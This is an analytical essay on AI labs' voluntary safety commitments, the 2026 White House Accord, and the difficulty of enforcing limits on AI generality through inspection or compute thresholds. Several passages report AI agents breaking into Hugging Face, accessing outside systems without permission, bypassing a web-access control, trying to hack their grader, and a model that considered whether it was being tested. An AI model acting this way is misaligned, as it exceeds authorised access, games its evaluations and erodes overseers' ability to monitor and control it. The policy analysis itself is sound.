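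Only a small minority of staff signed even this mild request at first. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these figures understate potential support. But in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the same day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though the request required no sacrifice from them.

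Careful wording also tends to get lost when other people describe the request. A day after the 2026 statement appeared, CBS News published a story headlined *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026), although the statement had not called for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not imply a ban on all AI research. A lab employee who supports a narrow, technical request may therefore have to defend a broader one to colleagues.

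### Why the appeals cannot isolate the wording

Lab leaders' different responses to "pause" in 2023 and "pace" in 2026 may not be due to the wording, because AI and the leaders' reasons for concern changed greatly in between. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

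Amodei's explanation for his own change of mind, that researchers now have a use for the extra time, does not depend on wording either.

The wording may also depend on who was already willing to agree. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the 2026 statement. If people at the labs helped choose the words, the statement partly reflects what the labs were already willing to accept, and their endorsement is weak evidence that the same language would persuade someone who was unwilling.

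In September 2026 Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, which was more than the July statement had requested, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours. This stronger request did better with lab leaders than the July one, which suggests that recent events and the sight of rivals agreeing mattered more than how little a request demanded. "Pace" may still have been a more acceptable word than "pause".

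A proper test would randomly assign lab employees to different versions of the request and compare how many agreed. If half would agree to one version, the experiment would need about 2,450 people per version, or almost a fifth of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point improvement, the largest effect Voelkel and colleagues found. Detecting an effect as large as Campbell and Kay's 33 points would take fewer than 40 people per version, so a small experiment could at least show whether Rossin's line of retreat makes a large difference.

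### When a retreat looks like self-interest

A request labs can easily accept may make others suspicious. When the lab leaders endorsed a slowdown, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether it was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". The article pointed out that a slowdown could delay stricter legislation such as Sanders's bill, burden smaller competitors with expensive safety standards, and give the labs time to earn back what they had spent. It could also give them an excuse if their models stopped improving.

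The last suggestion now looks weak because the models have continued to improve rapidly. The others are plausible, but a company can benefit from a slowdown and also sincerely believe it is necessary. Kafka and colleagues' idea of solution attraction, that people who would benefit from a remedy may find it easier to believe in the problem, could explain this without assuming deliberate deception.

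Rossin's request would be less open to this suspicion if a lab accepted it fully, because giving up general models would cost the company a lot of money, even if it did little harm to the researcher's career. A weaker version that let the lab keep its best products would cost less but convince fewer people.

A gentle request can also make the danger seem smaller. In a critique that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares complains that the July statement describes a good outcome from AI as merely "not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it. A researcher who is told that AI may kill everyone, and is then asked to make it somewhat narrower, may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the warning.

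Mowshowitz agrees that the statement was softer than the situation deserved but supports the final wording. He thinks it is enough at first to get people to agree that some measures are necessary, and advocates can argue later that those measures are insufficient. This is sensible if they have time for a second campaign, but someone who expects recursive self-improvement within a year or two has less reason to rely on one.

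Softening a request can lose supporters as well as gain them. Yudkowsky (2023) did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argued that nobody would solve the safety of superhuman intelligence in six months and that it could take at least thirty years.

### Whether a mild request becomes the ceiling

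Advocates who win a moderate measure may then find that no one will agree to a stronger one. Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe argue that this happened with responsible scaling policies, the companies' own safety promises. They complain that supporters made a moratorium look extreme by presenting these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground", and that Amodei used the policies in the same way. Politicians and investors could then conclude that there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful AI.

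A related worry in climate policy is that people will make less effort to cut emissions if they hear that engineers might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested this on 2,284 Americans, who could donate real money to climate charities. Learning about the technology had no significant effect on donations, and the researchers ruled out a large one. This suggests that an easier remedy need not weaken ordinary people's support for a harder one. The result is less reassuring about companies and politicians, who may favor an easier remedy to avoid the harder one.

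So far, the July statement has not stopped people from asking for more. Amodei proposed an actual slowdown less than two months later. The same month, the legislators behind the three state laws on frontier AI borrowed the language of pacing, and they seem to have used the mild statement as a starting point for a stronger request. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the labs to work together and said that coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

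A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post mentions the "radical flank effect", in which uncompromising campaigners make moderate ones look more reasonable. That would be a reason for some advocates to ask for narrow AI while others keep demanding a halt, but it depends on the moderates not calling the others extremists.

### Whether softening is dishonest

Leahy and Gabe also object on moral grounds to people who think AGI development should stop but, believing this is politically impossible, advocate something milder and keep quiet about their real view. They consider it lying to hide one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others, even if every sentence is literally true. They say this silence also makes honesty harder for others. People repeatedly told them they were in the minority in wanting to stop, partly because others who agreed would not say so.

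Several readers objected to calling this lying. One compared it to a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is dishonest only if the campaigner denies wanting $20. Another suggested that many people in AI safety don't call for a halt because they don't think one is necessary.

The minimum-wage comparison is a good defence of asking for a second-best policy, but it doesn't excuse misleading people about the danger. One commenter gave an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he most feared causing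 "significant harm to the world", which was true but much vaguer than what he had once written.

Rossin's post meets the stricter standard because it says openly that poorly aligned AGI tends to destroy the world and that a complete stop is unrealistic. A campaigner could be equally open with a lab by saying, "We would prefer you to stop, but if you won't, please keep your systems narrow." This might weaken the psychological advantage, since it reminds researchers of the remedy they dislike. But they would still have an option that let them keep their jobs, and they would be less likely to feel deceived if the campaigner later asked for more.

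### Signing and complying

Most people can sign a statement without giving up much. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to act, so a signatory could support it and then do the same work as before. Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced a new AI company four months later. Voelkel and colleagues found a similar gap on climate change, where messages changed what people said but not how much they donated.

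An employee's signature also doesn't bind the employer. Researchers may accept Rossin's line of retreat because it protects their jobs, but executives decide which models to train, and the request does little to protect the company's revenue.

The invented request described earlier had a 60% chance of adoption, a 30% chance of obedience and a 20% chance of effect, which gave it a 3.6% chance of success. If better wording raised the chance of adoption by four percentage points, the chance of success would rise to 3.8%, compared with 4.1% if it raised the chance of obedience by the same amount. Wording that attracts signatures by being vague could also make obedience less likely, because it would be hard to tell whether a lab had broken its promise.

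## Whether AI companies keep voluntary promises

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, so their record can be checked before anyone asks them for more. Most of the promises were about oversight, a few were about when to stop development or how fast to proceed, and some are too recent to judge. In general, the companies have kept the easy promises better than the hard ones, and they have rewritten several of the hard ones before anything forced them to comply.

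### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy to run the model). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment and no system for monitoring compliance.

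Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

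| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |
| All 16 companies | 53% |

The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple came last with 13%.

The results for particular indicators are more useful than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Good security for model weights is expensive and customers rarely see it, and 11 companies had published nothing that earned a point for it. The average security score was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 23%, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

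These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The average for watermarking and related methods was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

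The study also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to. The 53% figure therefore should not be read as the chance that a lab keeps its word, or used in place of the invented 30% chance of obedience in the earlier example.

Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were also too vague to break. Others had a narrow scope. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version compared new models with the company's own best model instead. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest that companies report progress after six months.

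A promise to keep AI narrow would need to be just as precise. If a lab promised only to "avoid unnecessary generality", it could release almost anything and claim to have complied.

### What the labs promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Several had also signed the White House commitments, but the group included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds.

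Most of the big American companies published a framework, which was the easy part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI at first produced only a draft, missed its own deadline for completing it, and published a final version in August 2025. The French lab Mistral had no comparable framework in time for the summit.

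Compliance after that is harder to judge. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. Both sides had an argument because the commitments required transparency but did not say how soon after a release a report had to appear.

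The promise not to develop a model was much more demanding, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. A company could therefore keep the promise by setting high thresholds or by concluding that its safeguards were good enough.

### How promises to stop changed

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, allowed further development of a model only if safeguards kept its risk below "critical". Meta's 2025 framework also required the company to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce.

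These policies influenced what the companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Its policy required those protections, which probably took considerable work but did not prevent the release. The promise to stop would have been much harder to keep, and Anthropic changed it before it was tested.

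Both companies also made their safeguards depend partly on what their rivals do. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy to say that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

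In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development on its own. It replaced the promise with published safety plans, regular risk reports and a weaker commitment to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

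Anthropic's defenders can point out that the earlier policy had escape clauses, and that some supporters of such policies never expected companies to hold back on their own for long. These supporters hoped companies would try out safety measures that governments could later require. This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it doesn't help Rossin's plan, because it treats voluntary restraint as preparation for regulation, and Rossin considers regulation doomed.

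The revised policy also brought some outside scrutiny, which made Anthropic easier to criticise at about the same time as it became freer to continue development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates research. It published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

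OpenAI's promise of computing power is a simpler case. In July 2023 it pledged to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The pledge was unusually specific and would have been expensive to keep. Less than a year later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to that share. Without those people's help, nobody outside the company could have checked whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

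The revisions fit the earlier comparison with a stag hunt. If labs agreed to keep their AI narrow, they would probably attach a similar condition about competitors. All the others could then abandon the commitment if one lab refused to join, or if they merely suspected it of cheating.

### The incident that changed the argument

In the summer of 2026 the labs had to confront the break-in described earlier, in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

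Some of these AI companies had already had incidents during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pausing some training and slowing some releases, but neither stopped development. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also reassigned some teams, and each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. This is good evidence that a lab will interrupt profitable work after a serious scare. It is weaker evidence that a lab would do as Rossin asks and give up general models for years, before they have caused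 any harm.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, is best known for calling for a slowdown, but the only step Anthropic promised to take by itself was about oversight. It said it would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access. The other two steps Amodei proposed, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depended on others.

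Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea of a slowdown that day. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators, and that Altman expected progress to remain rapid. He said "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so the company could keep accelerating and still claim that it had slowed down.

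Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, also objected, but he challenged the labs to slow down themselves if they thought it necessary, without waiting for the government. That is a reasonable challenge to a company that says its own work is dangerous, but a poor test of sincerity, because a lab might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to achieve little by doing so alone.

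### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use.
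2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator to carry out its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three and receive their reports.

The first layer clearly refers to the summer's incidents. It says companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). None of the four layers would limit how fast a company develops AI or how general its models can be, which helps to explain why Zuckerberg could sign.

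Trump described the voluntary White House AI safety accord as morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord did not require the companies to change much. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls don't always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

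Controls also depend on executives heeding warnings. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own source of information might have made those warnings harder to ignore, so the fourth layer could be valuable if companies appoint people willing to use it.

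The government has since added some pressure. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the White House's new AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

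In December the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire outside evaluators by 31 December, and have their internal controls and board committees in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

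Setting dates improves on the 2023 commitments because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which describes the accord as "nonbinding". Both descriptions can be true if the companies have agreed to firm dates for duties that nobody can enforce.

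Another voluntary arrangement is harder for the public to judge. In June Trump signed an order letting the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree (Newsday, 2026). Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to publish the framework for this vetting. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't tell whether companies are following it.

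### Whether anything slowed down

Anthropic has taken the most specific steps to act on talk of pacing. Amodei said on 30 November that embedded evaluators had begun work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it. The company also adopted the experimental 14-day wait described earlier.

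Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is substantial relative to a rival's lead. If Anthropic would otherwise have produced a new model every six months, the delay would make one of those intervals almost a quarter longer. If the company then returned to its old schedule, its later models would also arrive six weeks late, but they would improve as fast as before.

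The industry shows little sign of slowing down. The leading labs kept releasing stronger models in October and November, as did China's Moonshot, which had not joined the September pledges. OpenAI introduced new products for more independent and persistent AI on the day its president signed the accord. Amodei wrote at the end of November that "now everything is happening faster".

This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Labs had probably started training many of the autumn's models before the leaders endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic's delay affects a model it has yet to release, so it wouldn't show up in the autumn's releases. Progress might also have been faster without the pledges. But the leaders set no common target for releases, computing power or capability, so there will still be nothing to measure them against next year.

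Critics complain more about how little Anthropic promised than about whether it will comply. Anthropic wants the law to require a longer wait, but Häggström objects that the company won't adopt one itself without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. In November commentators argued over a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, support it, while the blogger Scott Alexander opposes it.

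Amodei gives a different account of how one company's restraint can matter, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is Amodei's own description of his company's influence, but OpenAI did commit to embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so. The accord then recommended outside evaluation to the other companies.

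Mowshowitz likes the hiring tactic but not the strategy as a whole. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have the most influence, so it encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so would set it back in the near term. The race to the top may spread practices that labs can adopt while still competing. But a lab that gave up general models would lose much of the commercial strength that makes its rivals take notice of it.

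### No lab has promised to limit generality

| Promise | What it covers | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Oversight and security | Companies met 53% of indicators on average, judging by what they published |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Oversight, with a halt if risks become intolerable | Most big American labs published frameworks on time |
| The labs' own promises to stop | A halt at a danger level each lab sets | Anthropic dropped its unilateral version; OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival has none |
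| Endorsements of pacing, September 2026 | Speed | No visible slowdown across the industry |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Oversight | First deadline is 31 December |
| Anthropic's further steps, November 2026 | Oversight and speed | Evaluators at work; training of one model delayed |

A company could keep all of these promises and still build a system that could do everything, provided the company was careful or slow enough. The labs' frameworks restrict certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but a company can usually comply by adding safeguards to a general model.

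The most recent pledges come no closer to keeping AI narrow. In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. LaCasse reports that developers are to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep it under human control, but it is unclear how binding the principles are. At the time of the signing, Hassabis said AI should be "the ultimate tool for science and human progress" and not a fully autonomous entity. His description resembles Aguirre's Tool AI, but it concerns autonomy, so a tool that could answer any question in any field would satisfy it.

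Governments have not called for narrow AI in their joint statements either. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes protecting citizens as a collective responsibility, but it also supports wider adoption of AI and does not endorse a limit on the number of things AI can do.

The closest precedents come from Microsoft and Moonshot, discussed earlier. Microsoft spoke of domain-specific superintelligence but made its firmer commitments about human control, and Moonshot withheld hacking material from a model that remained general. Neither case is much evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to stay narrow. There is better evidence on whether companies would make that promise at all, since they have volunteered for auditors, board committees and waiting periods, but apparently none has offered to give up general capabilities.

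### What happened in other industries

Chemical companies made similar promises a generation earlier. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned the public against the whole industry. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. For many years the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled companies that ignored the codes.

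King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the official inventory of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the group's reputation without keeping the group's commitments.

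Heavy polluters may have had more reason to join, which would bias this comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% on average. But when the same two researchers studied accidents, they found that membership made them much less likely. This may be because an accident destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

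The same difference could affect AI. A promise to limit generality is more like a promise to cut pollution than a promise to prevent accidents. A lab whose agents break into another company suffers embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps a pause in training, so it has its own reasons to prevent another break-in. But when its models become more general, the lab profits and suffers no immediate harm, while everyone shares the added danger.

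Penalties can also affect which companies join. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared programmes run by four trade associations and found that weak ones tended to attract dirtier companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner ones. A voluntary agreement to keep AI narrow might have a similar problem if companies could join for the publicity and continue as before without penalty.

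Companies are also more likely to keep their promises when regulators monitor them closely. Short and Toffel (2010) found that, among American facilities that had promised to monitor their own compliance with the Clean Air Act, those under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through. Voluntary restraint may therefore work best where regulation is already strong, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it can replace regulation.

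Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The Institute graded each plant, and its president shared the results with all the chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade was humiliating. Grades also affected insurance premiums. In the late 1980s, the Institute's criticism of Philadelphia Electric helped force out its top executives.

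Frontier AI companies have some of the same advantages. They are few, their leaders know one another, and a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all. Amodei's advice to treat the Hugging Face incident as everyone's failure resembles how the utilities thought after Three Mile Island. The accord's outside evaluators and regular meetings could develop into something like the Institute.

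But the utilities also had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and the Institute could turn to it when a company refused to improve. The utilities had much less reason to cheat than AI labs do. Most were regional monopolies, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. If a frontier lab withdrew its general model, its customers could switch to another lab's model the same day.

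## Whether breaches can be detected and punished

Inspectors at American nuclear plants knew roughly what a badly run reactor looked like, but nobody has a comparable idea of what an AI system that has become too general looks like. A lab could break a promise to stay narrow without realising it, and an outsider could suspect a breach for months without being able to prove it. Breaches of a halt or a law are easier to define, though some would be just as easy to hide.

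| Strategy | What a breach looks like | Who could see it | How soon | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab promises to stay narrow | A model has useful skills outside its field | Staff, any evaluators the lab admits, and customers if the model is on sale | Months, or never if the lab keeps the model in-house | Bad publicity, perhaps a claim of deception |
| A treaty halts development | A training run over the limit, or banned research | Inspectors, chip makers and spies; for research, mainly colleagues | Weeks for a huge cluster, perhaps years for a small one | Trade measures, possibly force |
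| A law sets safety duties | A missing test or report, or an unsafe release | Regulators, auditors and staff | Days for a missed deadline, months for a false report | Fines, court orders, withdrawal from sale |

The times are rough judgements, since no such treaty exists and the laws are new.

### Why breadth is hard to police

An inspector needs a measure of generality that the lab also accepts. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper led by Hendrycks, is one of the more careful attempts at one. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide thinking into ten areas, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives a system up to ten points in each for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

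The total score combines breadth and skill, so a system with full marks in five areas and none in the other five would score 50, as would one with half marks in all ten. The ten separate scores would distinguish these two systems, but they would still not show whether a system is narrow. Law and medicine both require reading, reasoning and memory, so a legal specialist and a general assistant could have similar scores. AlphaFold would score close to zero, as would a program that could only design pathogens.

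Even with a better measure, an inspector can test only a sample of what a model can do. Suppose a supposedly narrow model can do 1% of all the tasks outside its field. If an inspector picks 100 of those tasks at random, there is a 37% chance that the model will fail them all and look narrow. With 300 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. Real inspections would be less reliable because a model may fail a task when asked one way and succeed when asked another, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the skill. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated.

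An inspection that finds no breach can also go out of date quickly. The computation needed to train a given model rises in proportion to the amount of text, so training on another billion tokens takes a ten-thousandth as much as the original training on ten trillion. A lab could pass an inspection and train the model in a new field a few months later without using enough computation for outsiders to notice. Most specialist language models are fine-tuned general ones, so they already have much of what they need to learn a new field. A protein model that had never learned ordinary language would need far more training to become good at legal work.

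### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Thresholds based on computation avoid most of these problems because they don't require anyone to judge what a model can do. For each token in training, a language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all:

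training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process each token count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much as Llama.

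| Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty, 10²⁴ | Ban | 38 times the threshold | 3.3 times |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | 3.8 times | 33% |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ | Safety reports | 38% | 3.3% |
| Aguirre's training cap, 10²⁷ | Ban | 3.8% | 0.3% |

Aguirre would also cap the computation used to run a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do at full speed.

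Aguirre and the treaty's drafters both want to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's cap on training computation is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, as the drafters assume, then in a little over six years developers could achieve under the treaty's cap what now takes as much computation as Aguirre's cap allows. Aguirre's cap leaves room for very capable general models, while the treaty's leaves a large margin for error.

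None of these thresholds measures breadth. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a specialist model with 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the same formula, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit, so the model would need an exemption. Training a much broader chatbot with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Most good specialist models are smaller than Evo 2. Training AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²² FLOP, so even the treaty would not restrict it. That is the right result, but the treaty would also not cover a small program for designing poisons, which regulators would have to control in some other way.

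### How thresholds wear out

A fixed threshold for training computation gets weaker as training methods improve, and nobody knows how fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance was halving every 2 to 22 months. After a year at the slowest rate, a training run at the threshold would perform as well as one 1.5 times as large did at the start. At the fastest rate, it would perform as well as one 64 times as large.

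Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than doubled in efficiency each year. This rate would reassure regulators if it also held for large models, but methods may improve at a different rate for them. The largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the treaty's limit.

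The rate may also have changed recently. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A regulator who had planned to lower a threshold in line with the old trend could have fallen behind within months.

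However, the figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, which a FLOP threshold would catch. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using research that had accumulated in the meantime. Broader measures of capability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. The analysis is therefore better evidence that progress can speed up without warning than that any threshold has lost six-sevenths of its value.

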